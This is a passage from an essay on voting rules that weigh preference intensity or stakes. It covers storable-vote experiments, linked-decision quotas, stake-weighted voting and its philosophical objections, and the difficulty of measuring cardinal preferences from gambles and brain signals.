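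Even so, the bonus vote can raise total welfare on average. Suppose that there are K decisions, that nobody can predict which side of each will be more popular, and that supporters and opponents have the same spread of intensities. Let a be a person's average intensity, t the average intensity of her most important decision, and θ the weight of the bonus vote compared with a regular one. Casella and Sanchez measure each rule by how much better it does than tossing a coin. The gain from storable votes divided by the gain from majority rule is

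(K a + θ t) / (a (K + θ)).

This is the average intensity behind each vote, divided by the average intensity overall. If there are four decisions, the bonus vote has a weight of 1, and intensities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then a is 0.5 and t is 0.8. The ratio is 2.8/2.5, or 1.12, so storable votes gain 12% more than majority rule.

This benefit can disappear when voters think some contests are closer than others. A voter should then use her bonus vote where the chance that it decides the contest (p) multiplied by how much she cares about the result (u) is largest, even if she cares more about another contest. If the two sides of every contest care equally and some contests are closer than others, in equilibrium everyone uses the bonus vote on the closest contest, and the winners are the same as under majority rule.

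### Students in the laboratory

The thresholds are hard to work out, and people who get them wrong might lose the rule's benefits. To test this, Casella and colleagues ran 13 main sessions with 182 students at Caltech and UCLA, who voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row. In nearly every session, the students repeated this 30 times. A computer drew each student's intensities at random, and students earned money in proportion to their intensities on the decisions they won.

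The researchers scored each session on a scale where 0% meant tossing a coin whenever a group disagreed and 100% meant always choosing the side with the greater total intensity. The theoretical predictions accounted for 97.5% of the variation in scores between sessions. On average, students achieved 93% of the possible gain over ordinary voting.

Few of the students followed the equilibrium strategy, however. In groups of two with two proposals, the best plan is never to split the bonus votes, but the most common behaviour was to cast one vote at low intensities, two at medium intensities and three at high intensities. Nearly all students did cast more votes when they cared more. In every session with two proposals, more than half of them broke this pattern in less than 10% of their choices. For groups of two, the researchers proved that any strategy in which votes strictly rise with intensity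 does better in total than ordinary voting, which helps explain why the students' voting worked even though it departed from the equilibrium.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the size of the group.

| People in the group | Average change in surplus compared with ordinary voting |
|---|---|
| 2 | +38% |
| 3 | −3% |
| 6 | +4% |

Two people who disagree under ordinary voting have to toss a coin, so storable votes can help a lot. With three people, ordinary voting already achieves about 86% of the possible surplus in theory, and storable votes can do harm at the last decision. By then one person may have three votes left and the other two only one each, so she outvotes the other two however little she cares about the decision.

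In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) studied a group that loses every decision under majority rule. Vote trading can't help such a group, because the majority already wins everything and has nothing to gain from a trade. In nearly all their sessions, committees of five students voted on two proposals, with a majority of three and a minority of two who disagreed on both. Each student had one regular vote on each proposal and two bonus votes. In one version of the experiment, all members of a group had the same intensity, and in the other, the computer drew each member's intensity separately.

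When intensities are the same within each group, the equilibrium on the first proposal is as follows.

| | Cares less than average | Cares more than average |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from the minority of two | 2 | 6 |
| Votes from the majority of three | 5 | 7 |

The minority has a one in four chance of winning the first proposal. It wins, by 6 votes to 5, only if it cares more than average and the majority cares less than average. Its chance on the second proposal is also one in four, since it wins there if it has saved its votes and the majority has spent more than it saved. The minority would win a third of the time under a rule that always chose the side with the greater total intensity, and never under majority rule. When intensities are drawn separately, its predicted chance under storable votes falls to about 19%.

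The minority's win rate and each group's payoffs in the experiments were close to what the theory predicted. Students again departed from the equilibrium numbers of votes but usually cast more when they cared more. Their mistakes hurt the minority more than the majority, whose members would probably have won anyway.

The difference between shared and separate intensities matters more as populations grow. If people's intensities vary independently and both sides draw them from the same distribution, the averages in two large groups are nearly equal, and the bigger group almost always has the greater total. Total welfare is then no longer a reason to protect a minority. It can still be one if something affects the intensities of a whole group at once, as when a dam threatens everyone in one valley. For two very large groups of nearly equal size with shared intensities, Casella and colleagues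 calculate that storable votes on two proposals capture three eighths of the possible improvement over tossing a coin, while majority rule captures almost none.

### Student elections and California propositions

Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, tested the single bonus vote with people's real preferences. They attached a short survey to the ballots in the 2006 student elections at two schools of Columbia University. Students rated from 1 to 10 how much they cared about each contest between two candidates or party lists, and said where they would have used one bonus vote. They collected 276 usable answers about three contests at the School of General Studies and 502 about four contests at Columbia College.

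Among these students, the bonus vote would not have changed any winner. But two sets of results are little evidence of how often it might, so the researchers simulated 10,000 elections at each school by drawing new electorates at random from the respondents. They also tried several assumptions about how students would use the bonus vote.

In one contest at Columbia College, the minority felt more strongly than the majority. The leading candidate had 230 supporters in the sample, with an average score of 4.9. The rival had 195, with an average of 6.1, which gave them a slightly higher total, 1,181 against 1,132. The researchers report that an intense minority like this one wins at least one contest with a probability of 15 to 30%, and that total welfare rises in 85 to 95% of such cases.

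The range depends partly on how students are assumed to use the bonus vote. Under their stated choices, the minority at Columbia College won at least one contest in 11% of simulations, and welfare rose in 86% of those. If everyone had used the bonus vote on the contest they gave the highest score, the minority would have won at least one in 23%. At General Studies, where the two sides in the close contests cared roughly equally, minorities won in about 15% of simulations, but welfare rose in at most 72% of those and fell slightly on average under the stated choices.

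The contest with the intense minority was also much closer in the sample than in the real election, which the leading candidate won by 1,060 votes to 634. A bonus vote would have been far less likely to change the real result. The simulations are therefore better evidence about how the rule works with realistic preferences than about that particular election.

Casella and Sanchez compared storable and quadratic votes on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bond issues. In May 2016 the researchers recruited 647 Californians through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant voted on the four propositions and divided 100 points among them according to importance.

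About half of the respondents then received one bonus vote. The rest used a simplified quadratic ballot, choosing among four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and one of weight 2. The squared weights in each option add up to between 4 and 4.5, so the options roughly follow a quadratic budget. To make the votes matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organization working for any proposition that passed.

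Both rules produced the same four results as majority voting. Casella and Sanchez again simulated 10,000 elections from each set of respondents. They also combined the two groups to compare the rules on the same preferences, using three models of how people might vote. The averages across the models were as follows.

| | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible surplus captured | 89% | 94% | 97% |
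| Simulations in which a minority won something | None | 18% | 34% |
| Share of those simulations in which welfare fell | Not applicable | 14% | 13% |

Quadratic votes let minorities win more often, though many of the extra wins brought only small gains. The differences in surplus were not statistically significant, so the comparison does not show that either rule is better.

The respondents' own choices did less well than the models. When the simulations used those choices, welfare fell in 28% of the elections the minority won under storable votes and 36% under quadratic votes. One problem with the quadratic ballot was that 40% of respondents chose the single heaviest vote, though the theory recommended it for only 24%. Under storable votes, 74% used the bonus vote on the proposition they had given the most points.

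### Linking many decisions

Storable votes improve on majority rule but usually fall short of the best possible result. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show that a stricter budget can get arbitrarily close to that result if there are enough similar decisions.

Their method asks people to say how strongly they care about each decision but limits how often they can give each answer. Suppose two people are choosing between options a and b. Each prefers a or b with an intensity of 1 or 2, and the four possibilities for each person are equally likely. When they disagree, the one who cares more should win, and a coin toss should settle ties. If there is only one decision, both will claim an intensity of 2.

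When a large number of such decisions are linked, each person must claim a strong preference for a on exactly a quarter of them, a weak preference for a on another quarter, and the same for b. The rule then treats every claim as true. Someone who claims an intensity of 2 wins with probability 7/8, because she loses only when the other person claims an equally strong opposite preference and she loses the coin toss. Someone who claims 1 wins with probability 5/8.

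Suppose a person has intensity 2 on one decision and 1 on another. If she tells the truth, she can expect 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375. If she swaps the two claims, she can expect 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125. Exaggerating about the less important decision uses up a strong claim that she needs for the more important one.

The general theorem covers any number of people and any finite list of options. The target rule must be efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise anyone's expected benefit without lowering somebody else's. As the number of linked decisions grows, the benefits people get in every equilibrium approach those they would expect under the target rule. A person who reports as truthfully as her quota allows can secure roughly that expected benefit whatever the others do, and a group gains almost nothing by coordinating its lies.

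Quotas sometimes force people to lie, because a person may care strongly about more decisions than her quota allows. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the proportion of forced lies shrinks in line with 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many decisions.

The original paper claimed that there is always an equilibrium in which everyone tells as few lies as possible. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample. A person must name each of the options a, b and c as her favourite once across three decisions, but her true favourites are a, a and b. She could tell just one lie by reporting a, c and b. But if c would be terrible for her in the second decision, she would rather tell two lies and report a, b and c. The correction allows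 for more lies of this kind, but their proportion still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, so the theorem holds under a looser definition of truthfulness.

The method requires much more information than storable votes do. Whoever sets the quotas must know how often each person is likely to hold each preference, and the decisions must be independent repetitions of the same kind of problem. A superintelligence might estimate the frequencies well. But if it expected someone to care strongly about a quarter of the decisions and she cared strongly about half, the quota would make her understate how much she cared about many of them.

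### Comparisons within one person

Like equal voice credits, stocks of votes and quotas of claims show which decisions matter more to the same person, but not whether she cares more than her neighbour. Casella and colleagues deal with this by assuming that everyone's intensities come from the same distribution. They ask what could justify assigning one group preferences that are twice as strong on average. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who wants to assign such numbers, but it doesn't show that people care equally overall. The California study similarly gives everyone 100 points, so its welfare measure treats each person's total concern as equal.

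People also need some idea of how many decisions are coming. In Casella's model they know the number, though not how much they will care about future decisions. Someone who doesn't know whether two decisions or two hundred lie ahead can't judge what a saved vote is worth, and whoever controls the agenda can exploit her uncertainty. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result for decisions spread over time also requires people to be patient, since a person who cares little about later decisions has little reason to save her strong claims for them.

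### A question that comes only once

If there is only one decision, a person's average intensity equals the intensity of her most important decision. Setting K = 1 and t = a in the formula for the bonus vote then gives a ratio of 1, so storable votes gain nothing over majority rule. As with voice credits, everyone would spend their whole stock on that decision and have an equal say.

A momentous decision at the end of a series could turn out worse. If it came as a surprise when the sixty in the running example had only two votes left each and the forty had five, the forty would win by 200 to 120, even if they hardly cared about it. If everyone expected it and saved all their votes for it, the sixty would win, but only regular votes, if there were any, would decide the earlier questions.

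Storable votes can still work for a single decision if people divide their votes before they know what the question will be. Suppose they know that one of ten equally likely questions will arise, and must divide their votes among all ten before finding out which. Each vote then has a one in ten chance of counting, but people have the same reason to favour the questions they care about most as they would if all ten decisions were going to happen. Once a superintelligence has put a single, unrepeatable question to humanity, this no longer works, because people have no other decision from which to save votes.

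## Giving more votes to those with more at stake

Weighting each person's vote by how much a decision affects her also works when there is only one decision. She gives up no influence elsewhere in return for a heavier vote.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They measure stakes by how well people's lives go, rather than by money. Under their principle, everyone with a stake in a decision, and no one else, should have some power over it.

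They argue that existing institutions already roughly follow this principle. Towns run their own affairs, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. If democracy required equal power for all citizens, everyone in the world would vote on every important decision. Individual rights fit the same pattern. What a woman believes is mainly her own concern, so she should decide it alone, and a majority that tried to decide it for her would violate the principle of democracy.

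### Respect, autonomy and results

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a common defence of equal votes, that they show equal respect, assumes people have roughly equal stakes. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people whom a decision barely affects overrule people with a great deal to lose, which shows little respect for those with more at stake. For example, a state that let the whole nation decide every village's local business would show all villagers the same low level of respect.

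They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. They argue that knowing more does not entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests, and that experts can still influence a vote by persuading others.

Their argument from autonomy starts with decisions that concern only one person, who has the most control over her life if she alone makes them. For shared decisions, they think people have more control over their own lives if they have the most power over the decisions that affect them most. Equal power over every decision would make people equally autonomous, but only slightly so, because the collective would rule every part of their lives.

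This argument is weaker for very large votes. *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* (2022) quotes the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, who argues that democratic decisions give each person a tiny share of control over many other lives and take away much of her control over her own. In a vote of all humanity, even someone with a thousand times the average weight would almost never change the result. Weights could still let the inhabitants of a threatened valley protect it together, though each of them would have little control individually.

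The third argument is that proportional weights lead to better decisions, and it rests on a theorem.

### The weighted-majority theorem

Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, on a scale that allows comparison between people, which is a large assumption. Let f be a function that rises with I but never gets steeper, so that a given gain counts for at least as much when it goes to someone worse off. When the choice is between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

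|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that better serves their own interests, this weighted majority rule ranks the options by the sum of f(I) over all people.

The proof compares the total weight behind each option. The weight behind x is what its supporters would gain from x rather than y, measured in f, and the weight behind y is what everyone else would lose from x rather than y. So x wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses, that is, when the sum of f(I) is higher under x.

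Suppose f is the square root. A person whose interests would rise from 1 to 4 has weight 2 − 1 = 1. A person whose interests would rise from 100 to 121 has weight 11 − 10 = 1. Their votes count equally, although the better-off person would gain 21 and the worse-off person 3. If f(I) were I, the better-off person would have seven times the weight.

The theorem also rules out cycles, which can occur under ordinary majority rule. Suppose three people must choose between a road, a clinic and a swimming pool. The table gives each person's interests under each option, with the square roots in brackets.

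| | Road | Clinic | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 100 (10) | 81 (9) | 49 (7) |
| Joel | 1 (1) | 36 (6) | 4 (2) |
| Kim | 36 (6) | 25 (5) | 49 (7) |
| Sum of square roots | 17 | 20 | 16 |

With equal votes, the road beats the clinic, the clinic beats the pool and the pool beats the road, each by two votes to one. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer a different one. With weighted votes, the clinic beats the road by 5 to 2 and the pool by 6 to 2, and the road beats the pool by 3 to 2. This order matches the ranking by sums, which cannot produce a cycle like the one under equal votes.

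Each pair of options needs its own weights. Joel has 5 at stake between the clinic and the road, but only 1 between the road and the pool. Suppose each person instead had a single weight equal to the gap between their best and worst options, which is 3 for Ines, 5 for Joel and 2 for Kim. The pool would then beat the road by 7 to 3, because Joel's weight would reflect his large stake in the clinic, which isn't part of that comparison.

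This is a lot of work, since ten options make 45 pairs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that applying their principle fully may be impractical, and offer it as a guideline. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) studied what a single number per voter can achieve. Suppose there are m options, each worth zero or more to every voter, and each person votes for her favourite with a weight equal to its value to her. The winner gets at least 1/m of the total weight, so its total value is at least that much. No option's total value can exceed the total weight, because no option is worth more to a voter than her favourite. The winner is therefore worth at least 1/m as much as the best option. Without information about stakes, no rule that always picks the same winner from the same ballots can guarantee any fixed fraction.

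Weighting votes by stakes can work even when the stakes are only roughly estimated. Flanigan and colleagues imagine a city voting on whether to allow taller buildings. Ten per cent of residents are renters who could lose their homes and have a stake of 100 each, and the other 90% are homeowners with a stake of 1 each. With 100 residents, the homeowners win an ordinary vote by 90 to 10, but the renters win the weighted vote by 1,000 to 90. If the city underestimated the renters' stakes by a factor of ten, the renters would still win by 100 to 90.

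### Strong feeling and small stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that strong feeling alone typically does not entitle someone to more power. This fits all three of their arguments: equal respect means considering everyone's interests, autonomy means control over one's own life, and the weights in their theorem measure interests.

A man might be enraged that people in a distant town dance on a holy day. If votes cost money, he might buy many. With voice credits, he could still buy some, but he would have less influence over things that affect him. If votes were weighted by stakes, his would count for almost nothing, because his life goes much the same whether the town dances or not.

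He might reply that a world without such dancing is the purpose of his life, so achieving it is part of his own flourishing. This reply has some force, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey grant that many theories of justice let people's interests depend largely on their own view of what matters. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, go further and count how important an interest is to the person who holds it. They would exclude the man's wish only under what they call a moral filter, which removes offensive interests such as an interest in harming others.

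Strong feeling can also reveal a stake that outsiders would miss. Angell and Huseby mention a small group of poor people who might lose a site important to their traditional way of life. Someone measuring only income and health might find no loss, and the group's distress would be the best evidence of one. It seems right to treat strong feeling as evidence about stakes, though other facts can outweigh it, as many do in the dancing case.

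In his 2015 Marginal Revolution post *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected to rewarding intensity for a different reason. He thinks it matters more for voting to encourage more reasonable preferences and a lasting consensus than to translate people's present preferences into outcomes. He fears intense minorities more than he welcomes them. If they could buy power, even at quadratic prices, they could recruit members and raise money more easily. He prefers rules that make people persuade one another, and he points to the Nordic countries, where he sees social pressures that discourage extremism.

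Cowen's evidence is mostly his impression of a few countries, and he admits that American extremism has also produced useful political ideas. But his point that a voting rule changes what people want is important. The theorems about quadratic voting don't address it because they take preferences as given. His point matters less for weights based on stakes, since people can't raise their stake in a distant town's dancing by getting angrier.

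### Large stakes and weak feeling

Suppose ten women never had any schooling and have learned not to want it. Their village is voting on a school for adults. The school would raise each woman's interests from 1 to 4, and the tax to pay for it would lower those of each of 100 better-off villagers from 100 to 99. If the women hardly care, adding up how strongly people feel could easily defeat the school. With square-root weights, each woman's vote has weight 1 and each taxpayer's about 0.05, so the school passes by 10 to 5 if the women vote for it.

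But if three of the ten women vote against the school, it loses by about 8 to 7. The theorem assumes that people vote for their own interests, and when they don't, giving them heavier votes does more damage. Weighting by stakes therefore helps people who want too little only if they still vote for what would help them.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that well-organized public discussion can correct false beliefs about what a policy will do. They don't claim to have solved the problem of preferences that have adapted to deprivation. They also hold that people have an interest in running their own lives and in having others recognize them as able to. Overruling the three women would harm both interests, and a theory of justice would have to decide whether the school justifies that harm.

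### Three ways to set the weights

Philosophers who think that votes should reflect stakes disagree about how. Angell and Huseby defend independent proportionality, which sets a person's weight on each decision by how much that decision affects her compared with others, whatever her weight on other decisions. They illustrate it with three people and three proposals. The numbers here are added.

| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
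|---|---|---|---|
| A's vote and stake | Yes, 5 | No, 1 | No, 1 |
| B's vote and stake | No, 1 | Yes, 5 | No, 1 |
| C's vote and stake | No, 1 | No, 1 | Yes, 5 |
| Result with equal votes | Fails, 2 to 1 | Fails, 2 to 1 | Fails, 2 to 1 |
| Result with votes weighted by stake | Passes, 5 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 2 |

Weighted votes let each person win the decision that matters most to her, which she would lose with equal votes, though she loses two that matter much less.

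In 2014, the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed instead that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect her. Someone with property in both Australia and the United States could vote in both countries, but her fractional votes would have to add up to one. They argue that giving people more votes for having more material interests would contradict the egalitarian idea behind democracy. In the table, equal totals give the same results as independent proportionality, because each person has a total of 7 at stake and would presumably divide her votes the same way.

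Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves give priority to the worse off, using a function f that gives extra weight to changes in the lives of people who have less. They argue that proportional voting would sometimes work against justice if stakes were defined without a theory of justice.

The three criteria give different results when people's total stakes or levels of well-being differ. Suppose Rosa's interests stand at 100, and each of three decisions could raise them to 121. Sam's stand at 1, and only one of the decisions affects him. He and Rosa want opposite results on that decision, and if it goes his way, his interests rise to 9.

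| Criterion | Rosa's weight on the shared decision | Sam's weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proportionality, measured by the size of the effect | 21 | 8 | Rosa |
| Equal totals, with Rosa dividing her vote evenly | 1/3 | 1 | Sam |
| Priority to the worse off, with f as the square root | 1 | 2 | Sam |

Equal totals favour Sam because he has fewer decisions to vote on, not because he is poor. Poor people often depend on more public decisions than rich people, because they can't pay for private alternatives. Suppose Sam relies on public housing, a clinic and a bus route, and a good decision on any one would raise him from 1 to 25. Rosa has a stake only in the bus route, where she has 21 at stake. Independent proportionality now favours Sam on the bus route by 24 to 21, and priority favours him by 4 to 1. Under equal totals Rosa wins, because Sam has to divide his vote among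 three decisions.

Angell and Huseby object to equal totals with another example. Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians, so Australia's border rules now affect them equally. Goodin and Tanasoca want people to have equal power over the world, and a vote in France has more influence on the world than a vote in Sweden, so their view implies that Albert should have less say than Brita in Australia. Angell and Huseby call this a fixation on resources for their own sake. Their example depends on measuring the power of countries, which they admit is speculative. Equal shares of votes would avoid this objection but not the problem with the bus route.

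One could also object that having many interests is like having expensive tastes, which other people have no duty to pay for. Angell and Huseby reply that giving someone a say in an extra decision takes nothing from people whom that decision doesn't affect.

Giving everyone the same total number of votes has a practical advantage, because people divide their own votes and nobody else has to measure their stakes. Flanigan and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind limits the worst possible loss in each election, but this limit weakens as people's total stakes differ more. Angell and Huseby grant that equal totals may be easier to apply and less intrusive, but their argument is about which rule would be ideal.

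Angell and Huseby have mixed success in objecting to priority for the worse off. They imagine a disadvantaged man who uses his extra weight to elect a politician whose unjust policies make him poorer, which gives him still more weight at the next election. This could happen, because the theorem doesn't cover people who vote against their own interests. Heavily affected people can make the same mistake under independent proportionality, although Angell and Huseby could say that voting badly is still an exercise of autonomy.

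They also claim that priority would give two equally well-off people equal stakes even if a decision affected one hugely and the other barely, but the formula in the theorem gives them different stakes. If both start at 100 and the decision would reduce one to 64 and the other to 99, their weights are 2 and about 0.05. The formula measures the change in a person's position, and the starting point only affects how much that change counts.

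### Whether the rich would have more votes

Giving more votes to those with more at stake could favor the rich, since a rich person may own land in ten districts and shares in a hundred companies, and so have interests in many decisions. Angell and Huseby reply that other people's interests in housing, recreation or the environment count too, and that having more money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a stronger interest. A billionaire could lose a large sum on one investment and live as before. They add that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They still accept that some rich people would have more total influence than some poor people.

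That last argument brings their view closer to giving priority to the worse off, since it gives extra weight to people who have less autonomy. They say that a principle for distributing autonomy is not a theory of distributive justice, but someone would still have to judge how autonomous each person is.

Priority reduces the advantage of the rich but does not remove it. If f is the square root, someone whose interests would rise from 100 to 400 has as much weight as ten people whose interests would each rise from 1 to 4. The remaining advantage is less worrying if interests mean flourishing, because extra money rarely makes a rich person's life four times better. It becomes a serious danger if officials use property to measure interests because it is convenient.

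A principle meant to protect vulnerable people can exclude them if their rulers choose the wrong measure of stakes, as rulers have done before. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that older voting systems excluded people without property partly on the ground that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. Crocker (2014) discusses an American billionaire's proposal to limit voting to taxpayers, with one vote per dollar of tax, and points out that the proposal also depends on an assumption about how government affects people.

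### Whether unequal votes are an insult

Another objection is that unequal votes make some citizens inferior to others, whatever decisions result. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* (Bengtson, 2020) attributes this view to the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, who believe that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals. Kolodny thinks equal power matters especially in politics, because people can't easily escape political decisions, the state enforces them, and there is no higher authority to appeal to.

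*One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* tests several versions of the objection against a system that gives the worst-off person two votes and everyone else one.

One version is that unequal votes cause people to treat each other as superiors and inferiors. But equal votes can do this too. If a white majority always outvotes a black minority, members of both groups may come to see the minority as inferior. An extra vote for the person with the lowest standing might raise that standing.

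A second version is that unequal votes can express contempt even if nobody intends it. If white people had two votes and black people one, the law would clearly express contempt for black people. But what a rule expresses depends on its context. A permanent minority could also reasonably take equal votes as a sign that its interests don't matter, and an extra vote for the worst-off person seems unlikely to express contempt for everyone else.

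The strongest version of the objection is that equal votes are part of what it means to be equals, so no good effects could make up for losing them. The article's reply is that people could have unequal votes at different ages but equal power over their whole lives. David Peña-Rangel, who defends this version, accepts that such a scheme can sometimes be compatible with equality. Another reply in the article is that some unequal relationships, such as those between teachers and students, are not unjust.

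One extra vote is an easy test, however. Under a full system of stake weights, millions of people would learn, decision by decision, that their votes count for a fraction of their neighbours'. Even the extra vote has a drawback, because it publicly identifies someone as the worst-off person in the community. Brighouse and Fleurbaey raise a similar concern when they reject weighting adults' votes by moral competence, partly because an officially low rating would humiliate people.

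Weights based on stakes are less insulting than that. A low weight means that a decision affects someone less than it affects others, which isn't a criticism. A person's weight also changes from one decision to the next. In the table of three proposals, each person has five sevenths of the weight on one decision and one seventh on each of the other two. That averages to one third, the same as with equal votes. The insult would be more serious if the same people had low weights year after year.

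Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, defend equal votes without assuming that equality matters in itself. They argue that people need enough of a say, and that the value of a vote depends on how many votes others have. A person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but has little power if everyone else has two. So they think it likely that only equal votes give everyone enough. Supporters of stake weights could reply that how much say a person needs depends on what she stands to lose. Someone with one vote against a hundred may have enough say over the colour of a distant bridge, but not over whether her house is demolished.

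### Who decides what counts as a stake

Weighted voting requires someone to judge how much each option affects each person's interests, and people disagree about what makes a life go well. If a new motorway would bring jobs and destroy a quiet valley, the weights depend on how much jobs and quiet are worth. Angell and Huseby object that giving priority to the worse off imposes one theory of justice before anyone has voted on it, when citizens should decide principles of justice together. Their own criterion has much of the same problem, because it also needs a theory of which interests count, a moral filter and a measure of how strongly people hold their interests.

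People could first vote on how to measure stakes, but that vote would need weights too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes on general political questions where stakes are roughly equal, which suggests that everyone could have an equal vote on the measure. The result would then set the weights for particular decisions. It would be hard to keep the first vote impartial, since people could often predict which measure would give them more weight.

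A superintelligence might be able to estimate how every option would affect every person, but this would not settle disagreements about values. If it chose how to measure people's stakes, its own judgement would help decide the result before anyone voted. People would still have to vote under this approach, because the weights measure how much each person has at stake but not which option they favour.

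The measure also has to cover people who can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want everyone's interests represented in proportion to their stakes, including those of children and future generations. Trustees would exercise the share of power due to anyone who can't vote. For the main political questions, they suggest dividing the job of representing children equally among all voters, and they think the case for having voters represent future generations is even stronger.

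Dividing the weight of future people equally among present voters could largely cancel the effect of weighting, because a decision about the long-term future might affect far more people who are not yet born than people alive today. In the running example, sixty people have weight 1 and forty have weight 3. If each voter also receives an equal share, t, of the weight of future people, A's supporters have 60(1 + t) and B's have 40(3 + t), so A wins again once t is above 3. At t = 100 the totals are 6,060 to 4,120, nearly the same ratio as in a vote that ignored stakes.

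## Estimating intensities instead of asking people to reveal them

If a ballot asked people how much they cared, nearly everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the 100 people in the running example rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 10, and the option with the larger total wins. An A supporter with intensity 1 can write 10 without giving anything up, which can only help A. B supporters can do the same for B. If everyone writes 10, A wins by 600 to 400, the same ratio as in an ordinary vote.

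Quadratic voting and storable votes discourage exaggeration by requiring people to spend money, credits or votes to make a strong claim. This requirement makes claims believable, but spending money favours the rich, and a budget of credits or votes reveals nothing about how much people care when there is only one decision. A superintelligence could drop the requirement if it could find out how much people care without relying on their claims. It might draw on the risks people take, the sacrifices they make, what they say and write, or their brain activity.

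### From gambles to a scale

Nora's choices between gambles put her present street at 80 on a scale from 0 (a car park) to 100 (a park). Building a consistent scale from such choices requires four assumptions. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) applies them to preferences between language models, but they work the same way for streets.

Completeness means that, given any two gambles, Nora either prefers one or doesn't mind which she gets. Transitivity means that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. Continuity means that as the chance of the park rises from 0 to 1, there is a point at which she doesn't mind which she gets. It would fail if she refused any chance of the car park, however small. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third possibility doesn't change her preference between them.

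Independence lets an observer predict choices that Nora hasn't made yet. Suppose a coin toss decides between the present street and the car park. She values the street as much as an 80% chance of the park, so she values the toss as much as a 40% chance of the park, and it scores 40. If a playground scores 50, she should prefer a guaranteed playground to the toss. If all her choices are consistent in this way, they determine her cardinal utilities.

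Real people sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice twice. Statisticians usually handle this by assuming that a person picks the better option more reliably when the gap between the two is larger. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is common in alignment training, the chance of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

where r is the score of each option. Someone who picks x 73% of the time has a gap of about 1, and someone who picks it 88% of the time has a gap of about 2. Her inconsistency then becomes evidence of how much she cares.

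Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The model would assign the same gap between the options in both pairs. How reliably people choose may show how easily they can tell which option is better, rather than how much the difference matters to them.

### Where the inference breaks

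Suppose Nora now chooses between a 25% chance of keeping the street and a 20% chance of the park, and gets the car park if she loses. Both chances are a quarter of what they were before, so independence implies that she still shouldn't mind which she gets. But many people are especially drawn to certainty, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. Without a certain option, Nora might need only a 15% chance of the park to give up her 25% chance of the street. The street would then score 15/25, or 60 out of 100.

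Her first set of choices implies that she minds the car park four times as much as she would welcome the park, while her second implies only one and a half times as much. Observing her for longer would not settle which ratio is correct. A superintelligence could treat her attraction to certainty as an error and correct for it, but it would first have to judge that this attraction wasn't part of what she wanted.

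People may also have no preference until somebody asks. Economists often value environmental projects by asking people what they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) found that people's stated values for environmental proposals did not correlate with activity in the brain areas associated with valuing things. In some participants, the stated values correlated with activity in a region associated with cognitive control and with changing strategies.

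This could mean that people work out an answer on the spot instead of reporting a value they already hold. It could also mean that the brain handles such values differently from those of ordinary goods. If the first explanation is right, a superintelligence might correctly predict a woman's answer to every possible wording of a question and still be unable to tell which answer was her preference.

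What people say can also conflict with what they do. A smoker may say he wants cigarettes banned but buy a packet every day. His purchases suggest that a ban would hurt him, so even the direction of his preference depends on whether we go by what he says or what he buys. A woman may say that a forest matters more to her than anything else on the ballot but never have given a dollar to protect it. She may be exaggerating, or she may care a great deal and expect other people's donations to decide what happens to it. When many people share a benefit, giving little towards it is therefore weak evidence of caring little about it.

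### Brain signals and free riding

The woman who leaves the forest to other donors is free riding on a public good, which benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. If a group asks its members how much they value such a good and charges them accordingly, they have reason to understate it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that no rule relying on reports alone can always meet all four of these conditions: choosing the option with the greatest net benefit, making honest reporting best for each person whatever others do, covering the cost exactly, and leaving nobody expecting a loss.

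Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, tried to get round this theorem by adding information from brain scans. Ten people each completed 50 rounds of decisions in a scanner. In every round, the researchers assigned each participant to a group of 5 to 25 people and told them how much an abstract good was worth to them, which was either low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10). Participants then reported their value as low or high, and could lie. The good cost $5 per group member, and the group bought it if the reported values added up to more than the total cost.

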